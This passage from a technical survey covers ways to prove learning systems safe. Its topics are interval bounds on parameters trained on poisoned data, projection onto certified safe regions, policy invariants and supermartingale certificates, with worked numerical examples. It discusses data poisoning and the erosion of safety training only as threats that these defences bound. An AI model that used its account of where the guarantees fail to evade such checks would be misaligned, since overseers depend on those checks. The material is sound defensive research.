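The first two steps use interval bound propagation, which replaces every number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound. To add two intervals, the verifier adds their lower ends and their upper ends. To multiply them, it computes all four products of their ends and keeps the smallest and the largest. Many networks use the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves others unchanged. ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so the verifier can bound its output by applying it to both ends of the input interval. Its slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so if the interval includes both, the backward pass has to allow for both slopes.

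For example, if a single neuron multiplies its input, 2, by a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, its output lies between 0.8 and 1.2. If the correct answer lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the error lies between −0.3 and 0.3. The gradient of the squared error is 2 × error × input, so it lies between −1.2 and 1.2.

The third step depends on what may change. If an attacker can replace an example with anything, its gradient could be arbitrarily large and no finite box would contain the result. The learner must therefore clip its gradients, limiting every entry of each example's gradient to the range from −κ to κ. Suppose a batch has four examples, whose gradients for some weight lie in [0.1, 0.2], [0.3, 0.4], [−0.2, 0] and [0.5, 0.6], and κ is 1. With no replacements, the average lies between 0.175 and 0.3. If the attacker may replace one example, replacing the third example's gradient with 1 gives the upper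 bound, 2.2/4 = 0.55. Replacing the fourth's with −1 gives the lower bound, −0.8/4 = −0.2. In a batch of 10,000, replacing one example can move the average by at most 0.0002.

The verifier makes this choice separately for each weight, although a real attacker has to replace the same examples for all of them. It also lets the attacker change n examples in every batch. Both simplifications are sound, but they make the box larger.

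Once training ends, interval bound propagation can bound the scores that the models in the box give each class. A prediction is safe from the attack if the chosen class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score. If the network is a policy that takes its highest-rated action, the same check can show that every policy in the box takes the same action in a given state.

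Bounding the parameters with interval arithmetic takes at most about four times as many operations as ordinary training, and Sosnin and colleagues found that it usually took less than twice as long.

### Why the box grows too fast

A learner with one weight shows the main weakness. Let the update be

θ′ = θ − 0.5(θ − y)

where y can be anything between 0.9 and 1.1 at each step, and θ starts at 0. The update moves θ halfway towards y. We can rewrite it as θ′ = 0.5θ + 0.5y, so if θ lies in an interval of width w, the exact width after the update is 0.5w + 0.1. The widths are 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and so on, approaching 0.2.

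Step 4 of the algorithm uses the original form, in which θ occurs twice. It bounds θ − y first and then subtracts half of the result from θ, as though the two occurrences could have different values. After the first update, θ lies between 0.45 and 0.55. The lower bound after the second update is 0.45 − 0.5(0.55 − 0.9) = 0.625, which uses 0.45 for the first θ and 0.55 for the second. With this form, an update turns an interval of width w into one of width 1.5w + 0.1.

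| Update | Exact range | Exact width | Naive range | Naive width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.675 to 0.825 | 0.15 | 0.625 to 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.7875 to 0.9625 | 0.175 | 0.6375 to 1.1125 | 0.475 |
| 10 | 0.899 to 1.099 | 0.200 | −4.67 to 6.67 | 11.3 |

The learner gets steadily closer to its target, while the bound on its parameters widens exponentially. Smaller steps don't help. With a step size of 0.05, the learner needs about 100 updates to make the same progress, and the naive width is then 26. Better data helps little, because making the range of y ten times narrower delays the growth by fewer than six updates. Clipping makes the growth linear at worst, because a clipped gradient can widen each parameter's range by at most 2ηκ per update.

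In this example, rewriting the formula solves the problem completely. The formula for a deep network can't be rewritten so simply, because each weight affects the gradient through many layers.

### Tighter sets and their cost

A box also cannot represent relationships between parameters. If every change to the data that raises one weight lowers another by the same amount, the box still includes points where both are high. A polytope, a flat-sided region defined by linear inequalities, can exclude those points by bounding the sum of the two weights.

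The tightest version in the 2025 paper describes the entire training run as one optimisation problem, with each parameter at each update as an unknown. A yes-or-no variable for each example records whether the attacker changed it, and at most n of these can be yes. Further yes-or-no variables record whether each ReLU is active for each example at each update. The weights and the signals they multiply are both unknown, so the constraints contain products of unknowns. Together with the yes-or-no variables, these products make the problem a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program. Solving it for the smallest and largest final value of a parameter gives exact bounds on that parameter, because the same θ now has the same value wherever it occurs. Maximising other combinations of parameters gives the sides of a polytope.

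Two changes simplify the problem. The first replaces each product with linear bounds on it, which gives a mixed-integer linear program. The second allows the yes-or-no variables to take fractional values, which lets the attacker partly change more than n examples. Making both changes gives a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time.

Sosnin and colleagues compared these versions on a classifier with ten parameters, 128 training examples and 14 updates. The attacker could flip one label. The widths below are totals over all ten parameters.

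| Method | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Linear program | 207.7 | 157 seconds |
| Quadratic program with fractional variables | 201.9 | 9.2 hours |
| Mixed-integer linear program | 16.6 | 2.5 hours |
| Exact mixed-integer program | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Nearly all the improvement comes from keeping the yes-or-no variables, and simplifying the products loosens the bounds very little. Sosnin and colleagues also trained a model for every possible flip, and for each parameter, some flip reached the exact program's bound. Trying every flip is a good verification method when there are only 128, but an attacker with ten flips would have about 2 × 10¹⁴ choices, far too many to try.

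The exact program grows quickly with the length of training because every update adds a new copy of the parameters. A network with two layers of 100 units, trained for 1,000 updates on batches of 100 examples, needs on the order of 20 million yes-or-no variables. Splitting the run into shorter windows makes each problem smaller, but only a box of parameter bounds passes from one window to the next. In the ten-parameter test, windows of five updates gave a width of 52.2 and took 15 hours, which was looser and slower than solving the whole run at once.

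CROWN, a refinement that needs less computation, replaces each activation function with linear upper and lower bounds and carries these through the network. It usually gives tighter bounds than interval arithmetic when the weights are fixed, but it can give looser ones when the weights are themselves intervals. Sosnin and colleagues therefore compute both and keep the tighter bound for each quantity. They found that CROWN helps mostly with deeper networks.

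### Tests on larger models

Only the interval version was practical for larger models. "Certified accuracy" here means a proven lower bound on a model's test accuracy after any allowed attack.

| Task | Part of the model in training | Batch size and passes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | Network with 50 hidden units | 10,000, one pass | Error bound still informative when every example can shift slightly |
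| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Linear classifier on 32 features | 60,000, three passes | Useful accuracy bounds for a small number of flipped labels |
| Retinal scans (OCTMNIST) | Last dense layer, 100 units | 6,000, two passes | Certified accuracy falls to the original model's at about 600 wrong labels per batch |
| Steering angles for a car | Dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 units | 10,000, two passes | Error bound worsens as more labels can shift |

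The retinal model was fine-tuned on a disease left out of its earlier training, and half of each batch showed that disease. The 600 wrong labels are thus 20% of the new data in a batch. With more than 600, the certificate can no longer rule out that fine-tuning made the model worse. The model was much weaker against an attacker who could also alter the scans at test time. Even with clean training data, input changes of just 0.009 brought certified accuracy below 50%.

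These runs contain very few updates. The digit classifier trained on 60,000 images with a batch size of 60,000, so its three passes were three updates. The steering dataset has 31,573 images, so the fine-tuning took at most eight updates. The electricity model took only about 200. Sosnin and colleagues say that useful guarantees often need larger batches and fewer passes than usual. Wider or deeper networks and higher learning rates loosened the bounds. An agent that spends months making small updates from a few recent experiences is close to the worst case for this method.

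Changing the learner can give stronger guarantees than improving the analysis. Deep Partition Aggregation, an earlier defence, splits the training data among separate models and has them vote, so each bad example can affect only one vote. On the digit task, it gave stronger guarantees than AGT in every case tested, but it used 3,000 models and took about 20 hours. AGT took a few seconds and analysed an ordinary training run.

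### Generalisation and privacy

Two papers from 2026 use AGT for other purposes. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) uses it to bound the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's average loss on new data and on its training data. The gap is small on average if replacing one training example hardly changes the model's losses. Earlier proofs that a replacement has little effect relied on assumptions about the loss function that neural networks often violate. AGT can bound this effect for the actual dataset and learning algorithm, and a statistical argument then extends the result to other datasets from the same source.

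The resulting bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than other sound ones, in tests ranging from toy data to classifiers on top of language models such as Gemma-4-E2B. One rival method, which relied on numerical estimates, repeatedly gave values below the true gap, so they were not valid bounds. But AGT's boxes still grow with depth and training time, and the bounds can become vacuous. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker also warn that a change to the training that improves the certificate may only have made the model easier to analyse. For the same reason, a designer who picks the learner with the best certificate may not be picking the safest one.

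Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning*, add random noise to a model's parameters so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data went into it. The noise has to be large enough to hide the effect of one example, so a tighter bound on that effect, called the sensitivity, allows less noise. For a linear regression trained with 16 updates, they cut the bound from about 0.25 to 0.015 by solving one mixed-integer program for the whole run instead of using intervals.

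They can also stop the box from growing. After releasing the noisy parameters, they restart the analysis from a box that contains only the released values, because the noise has already accounted for the influence of earlier data. This does not work for a safety proof made in advance, because the proof has to cover every value the noise could produce.

Ghitu and Wicker estimate that each AGT pass takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training, and their method needs several passes. The required noise also grows with the number of parameters, so they recommend the method for compact models or for a small trainable part of a large one, and their digit classifier had 45 parameters.

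### When the policy chooses the data

AGT assumes a dataset that exists before training, in which at most n examples change. But an agent's data and their order depend on its policy, so neither is fixed in advance. If one altered experience makes a robot turn left instead of right, it enters a different room, and everything it observes afterwards may be different, so no small n covers the changes.

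One response is to allow every example to change. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker already need a bound of this kind, a box that contains the result of training on any dataset of the given size. Clipping the gradients makes this box finite, because no weight can move by more than ηκ per update. In one of their toy tests, the step size η was 0.05, the clipping limit κ was 0.1 and training took 200 updates, so each weight could end up at most 1 from its starting value. The bound holds for an agent in any environment, but a box that large will usually contain some terrible policies, and it keeps growing as long as the agent learns.

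A better bound has to use the fact that the environment limits what an agent can experience. Let X be a set of environment states and Θ a set of parameters, which at first contain only the allowed starts. The computation then repeats these steps:

1. Bound the actions that policies in Θ can take in states in X, and the next states, observations and rewards that can follow.
2. Bound the results of updating any θ in Θ on this experience.
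3. Add the new states to X and the new parameters to Θ. Stop if neither set has grown.

A larger Θ allows more kinds of experience, which may enlarge Θ further. If this process stops at a fixed point, X and Θ together form an invariant of the joint system. Θ then contains every reachable policy, however long the agent runs, whereas AGT covers only a fixed number of updates. If the learner keeps running averages or stores old experiences, the sets must include those too.

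We can turn the one-weight learner into a simple agent by letting its policy affect what it measures. Suppose y now lies within 0.1 of 3 − 2θ. The update becomes

θ′ = 1.5 − 0.5θ, give or take 0.05

The first update from 0 gives a value between 1.45 and 1.55, so we enlarge Θ to the interval from 0 to 1.55. Updating any value in that interval gives a result between 0.675 and 1.55, which is already in Θ, so the computation stops. This proves θ stays between 0 and 1.55 forever.

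That proof used the exact relationship between θ and y. A verifier loses this relationship if it first bounds the data over all of Θ and then bounds the update separately. If Θ has width w, the data have width 2w + 0.2 and the updated parameters have width 1.5w + 0.1. This is always greater than w, so no interval, however wide, can pass the check. Naive arithmetic gave the same growth in the earlier example, because it treated two occurrences of θ as independent. Here the growth occurs because the verifier does not track which policy collected which data. A practical method would therefore need to track how the data vary with the parameters, and tighter bounds on the gradients alone would not be enough.

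Random exploration makes the computation simpler but the result weaker. If the agent sometimes tries every available action, any experience that the environment can produce is possible under every policy, so the data bound no longer depends on Θ. The verifier only needs a set of parameters closed under updates on all of that experience, but this set can be unbounded, as it was for the high-gain learner.

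AGT and the two follow-ups do not compute this fixed point. *SafeAdapt* does not need to, because it projects every update back into its certified region of parameters, whatever data the agent has collected.

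## Safe regions of parameter space and projection onto them

A designer can restrict training to a safe region of parameter space instead of computing where training might lead. The designer first proves that every parameter setting in the region meets the specification. After each update, a projection step moves the proposed parameters to the nearest point in the region. The proof concerns only the region, so it holds for any data and any learning rule. In the joint system, the states whose θ lies in the region form an invariant by construction, whatever the optimiser state and stored data contain.

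Training a model on an unrelated task can change its old behaviour. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proves that if fine-tuning moved a model in a random direction, it would almost never disturb a small set of sensitive directions, but real fine-tuning runs systematically violate that prediction. A common remedy, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. A strong enough incentive can outweigh that penalty, whereas projection sets a hard limit.

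### Safe updates and locally invariant domains

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, define what such a limit has to achieve. Let φ(θ, x, y) score a model with parameters θ on an input x whose correct answer is y, with lower scores better. In their experiments, the average score is one minus the accuracy. An update mechanism M takes the current parameters and a new dataset D′ and returns a change to the parameters. It is δ-safe if, for every possible D′,

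E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ

where E is the average over the original task's distribution of inputs and answers. The definition does not require the model to learn anything from D′, so a mechanism that never changes an acceptable model is δ-safe.

A locally invariant domain (LID) is a connected set T of parameters that contains the current θ and whose members all have an average score of at most δ. Projecting onto T makes any update mechanism δ-safe. A larger domain is never worse for the new task than a smaller one inside it, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest.

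The search for safe regions is limited to boxes, because searching over sets of every shape is intractable. Projecting onto a box takes very little computation, since it only clips each parameter to its range.

A box can leave out many safe settings, even in a model with two weights. Suppose the model multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. Both weights are currently 1, and their product must stay between 0.5 and 2. The safe settings form an endless curved band that includes (10, 0.1). But any box containing both (10, 0.1) and (1, 1) also contains (10, 1), whose product is 10. The largest safe box has an area of only 0.5. One such box lets both weights range from 0.71 to 1.41. Projection onto it turns an unsafe update to (1.8, 1.3) into (1.41, 1.3), whose product is 1.84. It also changes some safe updates, turning (2, 0.6) into (1.41, 0.71).

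Another box with the same area lets w₁ range from 1 to 2 and w₂ from 0.5 to 1, and a third swaps those ranges. If the next task requires a large w₁, the second box is much more useful than the third, but we can't tell this by comparing their areas.

### Searching for a large box

For a neural network, interval bound propagation gives an upper bound on each example's score that holds for every θ in the box. The average of these bounds, B(T), is an upper bound on the average score of every model in the box. The search then works with the expression

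size(T) + λ(δ − B(T))

where λ is a price for breaking the safety limit. Each round has two steps:

1. Raise λ if B(T) is above δ, and lower it, though never below zero, if B(T) is below δ.
2. Move the ends of the box in the direction that increases the expression, keeping the current θ inside.

These steps form a primal-dual method, which alternately updates the solution and the multiplier on its constraint. A small multiplier lets the box grow, and a large one shrinks it where that reduces the bound most. (The paper prints the formulas for these steps with their signs reversed.)

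The second step needs a quantity that changes smoothly, but accuracy jumps whenever a prediction flips. The search therefore uses "soft accuracy", the average probability that the model gives to the correct class. A final check uses ordinary accuracy to recompute the bound for the finished box. The guarantee depends only on this check, so it holds even if a poor search produces a useless box.

In one run, the box was still growing after 1,000 rounds, but the boxes that allowed the best learning on the next task appeared early. Later rounds mostly widened the ranges of weights that hardly affected the output, while the weights that mattered most stayed almost fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save intermediate boxes and certify each one. During later training, they project onto either the nearest box or the one that gives the lowest loss on the current batch.

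### Several tasks, and the forerunner

To protect several earlier tasks, a learner must stay in a region that is safe for all of them. Finding the intersection of regions of arbitrary shape is NP-hard, but intersecting boxes is trivial. If a weight may range from 0.2 to 0.9 for one task and from 0.6 to 1.5 for another, it may range from 0.6 to 0.9 for both. The intersection always contains the current θ, provided the model learned each task well enough to have a safe region for it. But the intersection can never grow as tasks accumulate, and it may leave little room for learning.

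*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) introduced this approach with an algorithm called InterContiNet. The algorithm trains the model inside the previous task's box, then takes the largest box around the new parameters that fits inside the old one and shrinks it until the worst-case accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the model's current accuracy. In one test the model reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task, so a fraction of 95% guaranteed at least 90.5% on that task from then on. InterContiNet stops at the first box that passes, whereas the later method also tries to make the box large.

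Wołczyk and colleagues tested it on Split-MNIST, which divides handwritten digits into five pairs that the model learns one after another. In one version of the test, the model is given the pair a digit comes from. In another, it only has to classify the digit as odd or even, and in the third it has to choose among all ten digits. The table gives average accuracy after all five pairs. SGD is ordinary training without protection, and Learning without Forgetting (LwF) trains the new model to imitate the old one's outputs.

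| Method | Pair known | Odd or even | All ten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 96.3% | 64.6% | 19.0% |
| EWC | 97.0% | 76.9% | 18.9% |
| LwF | 97.0% | 82.8% | 49.4% |
| InterContiNet | 98.9% | 77.8% | 40.7% |

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs also split into five pairs of classes, InterContiNet reached 72.6% accuracy when the pair was known, compared with 93.0% for LwF. Its guarantee was nearly useless because the chosen fraction was only 10%. A model with 95% accuracy on a pair was guaranteed only 9.5%, while guessing would get 50%.

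Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues (2024), in *HINT*, note that it is hard to make boxes for different tasks overlap when there are very many weights. They instead put the boxes in a small space of task codes, which a second network turns into weights. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues consider this not strictly sound, because no hard constraint limits changes to the second network.

### From test points to a guarantee for the whole region

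The definition of a safe update refers to an average over every input the task could produce, but a verifier has only a finite sample. Hoeffding's inequality limits the resulting error. For scores between 0 and 1 and N independent examples, the true average exceeds the measured average by more than

√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

with probability at most β. With 5,000 test points and β = 1%, this comes to 0.021, or about 2.1 percentage points. A certificate of 90% accuracy therefore requires a measured accuracy of about 92.1%. With a single test point the correction would be 1.5, which is more than the whole range of possible scores, so the verifier could certify nothing.

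Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues state the inequality for one updated parameter vector, but a region contains infinitely many. The sample is misleading about any one vector with probability at most 1%. The chance that it is misleading about at least one of them could be much higher, and the learner might end up at that vector. Adding up the separate chances of failure works for a short list of models but not for an infinite set.

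The interval bounds avoid this problem. For each test example, let h be 0 if the verifier can prove that every model in the region classifies it correctly, and 1 otherwise. Once the region is fixed, h has one value per example, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to its average. No model in the region can have a higher error rate than the true average of h. One correction of 2.1 points therefore covers the whole region, even if someone who has seen the test examples chooses the update.

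This reasoning fails if the search for the region used the same test points. The search widens the box wherever those examples allow it, so the measured average of h tends to be lower than it would be on fresh data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains the general rule that a test set gives a valid estimate only for something chosen independently of it. The main algorithm in *Provably Safe Model Updates* computes each region from the data that trained the model, although the paper's text calls for a held-out set. The InterContiNet paper acknowledges that its guarantees also come from training data.

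A sound procedure would train the model on one set, search for the region on another and run the final check on a third. Checking several saved boxes requires a slightly larger correction. The Split-MNIST search runs for 200 rounds and saves a box every 20, and certifying all ten boxes with a total failure probability of 1% raises the correction to 2.6 points.

### What the certified learners could still learn

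Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran Split-MNIST 100 times with a small convolutional network. When the network was told which pair of digits an image came from, every method retained its earlier tasks. In the two harder versions, accuracy fell for all methods as tasks accumulated. Projection stayed competitive with EWC and LwF, and it gave a lower bound on accuracy under any future training. InterContiNet's boxes tended to collapse, leaving little room to learn. Projection took 43 seconds to learn two tasks, including 13 seconds to compute the region, compared with 70 seconds for InterContiNet and 16 for SGD.

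Their tests of how to shape the region show how much a safety constraint can limit learning. In the all-digits version, a model confined to an ordinary region reached only 20% accuracy on its second pair of digits. They then used a few examples from the second task to identify the weights that task would need, and froze the other 82.5%. This raised accuracy on the new pair to 73%, with the same kind of guarantee for the old pair. Without examples from the second task, the best result was 39%. The largest box was therefore a poor choice for learning, and finding a better one depended heavily on having examples from the next task.

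The CIFAR-10 experiments used an 18-layer image network trained on the first pair, with only the last layer updated afterwards. Projection was more accurate than the other methods at telling animals from vehicles, but its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy the unprotected methods achieved. Telling all ten classes apart remained extremely hard for every method.

The language tests also changed only a linear layer, on top of frozen embeddings (lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text). For hate speech, they used embeddings from five models, trained the layer on one dataset and adapted it to five others. For sentiment, they trained the layer on English reviews and adapted it to other languages. The certificates were informative in both cases, and adaptation usually reduced accuracy only slightly. But the hate-speech comparison does not isolate the effect of projection,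 because the baseline used only M2-BERT embeddings. A different model with projection could beat it by having better embeddings.

The sampling correction is larger for these certificates because they concern balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class. If only 500 of 5,000 test comments are hateful, applying Hoeffding's inequality to each class separately gives a correction of about 4.9 points.

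### Why the early layers barely move

The experiments on larger models changed only the last layer, where interval bounds work best. Each weight there affects one class's score once, so the bounds for a single example are exact. The bound on the average is still somewhat loose because it lets each example have its own worst-case weights, while a real model has one set of weights for all examples.

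The effects of weight changes in earlier layers are much harder to bound. Consider a network with 100 units per layer, signals of size 1 and weights of size 0.1. If every weight in the last layer can vary by 0.01 either way, each output can vary by 1. If the weights in the layer before can vary by the same amount, each of that layer's signals can also vary by 1, and the bound on the output widens to 100 × 0.1 = 10. Each further layer can multiply the width by ten again. The search therefore gives early weights almost no room, so the model can adapt mainly in its final layers. *InTAct* (Krukowski, Helm and colleagues, 2025) avoids this growth by limiting how much the output of each classifier layer may change on the signals that earlier tasks produced. Its theorem covers individual layers but not the network from end to end.

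The shape of the region is another obstacle for language models. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) found that freezing some of a model's weights did not adequately preserve its safety training, and suggests that the information behind that training is spread over many directions in weight space. A box that protected this information would probably have to be narrow for many weights at once. Regions with slanted sides could fit better, and the definition of a LID permits them, but the experiments used boxes.

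### Average accuracy and an agent's actions

A certificate of 99% accuracy gives little assurance about an agent, though it would be excellent for many classifiers. If each action independently had a 1% chance of being a serious mistake, the agent would get through 100 steps without one only 37% of the time. The mistakes also may not be independent, because an updated policy can lead the agent into the very situations where it chooses badly. The certificate doesn't account for this change, since it is an average over a fixed distribution.

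*SafeAdapt* replaces the average with a check of every state in which some action is unsafe. Its certificate needs no sampling correction because no such state is left out. In each of these states, the policy's total probability for safe actions must exceed M/(1 + M), where M is the largest number of safe actions in any of them. If M is 3 and a state has three safe actions and one unsafe one, the safe actions must have a total probability above 3/4. At least one of them then has a probability above 1/4 and the unsafe action has one below 1/4, so the policy's most probable action is safe. The certified region is a box in parameter space where every policy meets this threshold in all the checked states.

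In one test, agents learned to cross a small frozen lake without falling into holes, then trained on a lake with the holes in different places. Afterwards, *SafeAdapt* measured how often each agent could still move around the original lake without an unsafe step.

| Training on the new lake | Safe runs on the old lake | Success on the new lake |
|---|---|---|
| Without protection | 10% | 100% |
| With EWC | 60% | 100% |
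| With projection | 100% | 100% |

On a larger grid, 8×8, the projected agent was still perfectly safe on the old lake, but its success rate on the new one fell to 88%, while the other two agents stayed at 100%.

The learning rule in these tests chooses actions partly at random during training, which breaks the assumption that the agent always takes the action it ranks highest. An agent could therefore fall into a hole during training even if its parameters stay inside the certified box. The certificate also covers only the old lake, because the list of unsafe actions came from the positions of the old holes.

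## Proving the environment loop safe for every policy in a region

*SafeAdapt* can check states one at a time because a single bad step is enough to drop its agent into a hole. A pendulum falls over gradually, and often no single action causes the fall. To prove a region of parameters safe for such a system, a verifier has to follow the environment over time under every policy in the region.

### One invariant for a box of weights

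*Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) studies policies that store a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single number, and draw fresh weights before each action. The distributions are usually bell-shaped, so the policy can draw any weights, including unsafe ones. Lechner and colleagues therefore accept a weight only if it is within ε of its mean, and redraw it otherwise. The accepted weights form a box W.

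Their certificate is a single invariant, Inv, for the whole box W. It contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and for every state x in Inv and every w in W, the next state f(x, π_w(x)) is also in Inv. The environment's next-state function f is deterministic and known. The weights can change at each step as long as they stay in W, so the certificate holds whether they come from a random draw or a learning rule.

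An invariant of this kind leads to a fix for the high-gain learner, whose environment follows x′ = (1.5 − θ)x. For every gain θ from 0.6 to 2.4, the factor 1.5 − θ lies between −0.9 and 0.9, so the interval from −10 to 10 is an invariant for all these gains. If the learner projects its gain onto the range from 0.6 to 2.4, the first update stops at 2.4 instead of 10.6, and x goes from 10 to 9, −8.1 and 7.29. Any other learning rule with the same projection would be just as safe.

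For harder systems, Lechner and colleagues train a second neural network, g, and let Inv be the set of states where g is at least 0. A verifier then looks for a starting state outside Inv, an unsafe state inside it, or a state in Inv that some weights in W would take outside it. They add any such counterexample to the training data and retrain g. If no counterexample exists, the proof is complete. If time runs out, the pseudocode returns "Unsafe", but this doesn't show that the box contains an unsafe policy.

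The verifier encodes the search for a way out of Inv as a mixed-integer linear program. Suppose a neuron receives nonnegative signals h, its weights have means M, and its bias has mean m. Its total input can then be anything from (M − ε)h + (m − ε) to (M + ε)h + (m + ε). These limits are exact because each weight acts only once per step. The solver also tracks how the signals in one layer depend on each other, which interval bound propagation does not do.

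The policies had 16 hidden neurons, and the environments had two or three state variables and piecewise linear dynamics. The table gives the largest ε that Lechner and colleagues could certify, as a multiple of the weights' standard deviation σ. In the last column, the training of g also started with examples from simulated runs.

| Task | Layers with random weights | Without simulated runs | With simulated runs |
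|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable linear system | Second | 1.5σ (569 s) | 2σ (760 s) |
| Unstable linear system | Both | 0.5σ (6 s) | 0.5σ (96 s) |
| Pendulum | Second | 2σ (220 s) | 2σ (40 s) |
| Pendulum | Both | 0.2σ (1,729 s) | 1.5σ (877 s) |
| Collision avoidance | Second | None | 2σ (154 s) |
| Collision avoidance | Both | None | 1.5σ (225 s) |

Without retraining on counterexamples, the method failed in five of the six cases. The certified boxes also contain less probability than their widths suggest. The pendulum policy has 65 weights and biases, and if they vary independently, only about one draw in 11,000 has all of them within 1.5σ.

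### Chains with adjustable probabilities

In a random environment, a designer may be able to prove only a limit on the probability of an accident. If there are finitely many states, the standard model for a whole set of policies is the parametric Markov chain, whose transition probabilities are formulas containing unknowns. Each choice of values for the unknowns gives an ordinary Markov chain.

Suppose a robot has to turn left at one junction and right at the next, but both junctions look the same to its sensors. If its policy turns left with probability p at each junction, it gets through safely with probability p(1 − p). That probability is at least 0.24 for every p from 0.4 to 0.6.

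The same p appears at both junctions because the robot cannot tell them apart. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2017), in *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis*, extend this idea to every POMDP and every policy with k memory states. Each state of their chain combines a state of the environment with a state of the memory. The unknowns are the policy's probabilities of choosing each action and each change of memory. Situations the policy cannot tell apart share the same unknowns, so the possible values cover exactly the policies with k memory states. The number of unknowns grows roughly with the square of k. For one grid world with 17 states, it rises from 3 without memory to 255 with eight memory states.

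Verifying a region means showing that no values in it violate the specification. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) proves that deciding whether some values make the probability of reaching a target at least λ is as hard as the existential theory of the reals, as it was for POMDP policies with a fixed amount of memory. Proving that the probability of an accident stays below λ for all values is the complement of this problem, so it is equally hard. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists the first problem as equally hard even for chains without loops. Finding a policy that never randomises and has a given amount of memory is NP-complete, according to *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025).

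A parametric chain can be verified in polynomial time if the number of unknowns is fixed in advance. This helps when a policy has two or three adjustable probabilities, but not when it is a large table or a neural network.

### Functions that do not rise on average

With infinitely many states, the probabilistic counterpart of an invariant is a function V that gives each state a number. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, let V depend on the parameters u as well as the state s. To prove that the system stays safe with probability at least p, for some p below 1, V(s, u) must meet four conditions for every u in the region:

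- V is never negative;
- V is at most 1 at every start;
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state;
- wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), its expected value after one step is no higher than its present value.

A quantity that never rises on average is a supermartingale. A gambler's money behaves this way when every game is fair or unfavourable. If the gambler cannot go into debt, the chance of ever turning £1 into £100 is at most 1 in 100. In the same way, if V starts at 1 or less and is at least 100 at every unsafe state, the system stays safe with probability at least 0.99.

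In the paper's main example, s starts between 2 and 3 and must not exceed 90. At each step, s changes by the sum of the agent's action a, a constant drift u between −0.25 and −0.125, and random noise spread evenly between −0.75 and 0.25. It stops moving if it falls below 0 or rises above 100. The certificate is

V(s, u) = 0.011s − u − 0.00002

The specification allows a 90% chance of an accident (p = 0.1), so V has to be at least 1.11 at unsafe states. It is at least 1.115 there, at most 0.283 at the start, and never negative. The noise averages −0.25, so s changes on average by a + u − 0.25, which is never positive if a is at most 0.375. The printed example allows actions up to 0.6, but then s can drift upward and the last condition fails. With a limited to 0.375, V would have to grow from at most 0.283 to at least 1.115 for an accident to happen. The certificate therefore proves that the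 chance of an accident is at most about 25%, which is a stronger guarantee than the specification requires.

This certificate holds for every permitted action, so if u is a constant of the environment, the certificate covers every learning rule that keeps actions at or below 0.375, however often the policy changes. Other certificates in the paper each cover only one policy, which the software finds along with V.

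Mallik and Žikelić handle parameters by making u part of the state and keeping it constant at every step. This is our joint system without learning, so the resulting theorem does not cover a u that the agent adjusts as it runs.

### When the policy changes during the run

Two simple policies show why this matters. Suppose the state has two coordinates, and each policy makes the environment multiply the state by a matrix:

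A₁ = [[0, 2], [0, 0]], A₂ = [[0, 0], [2, 0]]

A₁ takes (x, y) to (2y, 0), and A₂ takes it to (0, 2x). Keeping either policy brings every state to zero within two steps. But if the agent starts at (1, 0) and alternates between them, using A₂ first, the state goes to (0, 2), (4, 0), (0, 8) and (16, 0), growing by a factor of 4 every two steps.

Checking every policy between A₁ and A₂ separately doesn't make it safe to switch among them. Let a policy with parameter t take (x, y) to (2ty, 2(1 − t)x), so that t = 1 gives A₁ and t = 0 gives A₂. Two steps with the same t multiply the state by 4t(1 − t), which is never more than 1. So if both coordinates start between −1 and 1, neither ever exceeds 2 in size under any fixed t from 0 to 1. A verifier could correctly prove that each of these policies respects a limit of 3, but a learner that jumped from t = 0 to t = 1 could still break the limit in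 two steps. Smaller updates only delay the violation. Alternating between t = 0.49 and t = 0.51 multiplies one coordinate by about 1.04 every two steps, so if that coordinate starts at 1, it passes 3 after 56 steps.

The separate proofs don't guarantee safety when the agent switches between A₁ and A₂, because they use different invariants. For A₁ we can take the states with |x| ≤ 2 and |y| ≤ 1, and for A₂ those with |x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 2. Under A₂ the system can reach (0, 2), which is in the invariant for A₂ but not the one for A₁, so the proof for A₁ doesn't apply if the agent switches to A₁ there.

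The robot at the junctions has the same problem. If it turns left with probability 0.4 at the first junction, and an update raises this to 0.6 before the second, it gets through with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, whereas every fixed policy in the region gets through with probability at least 0.24.

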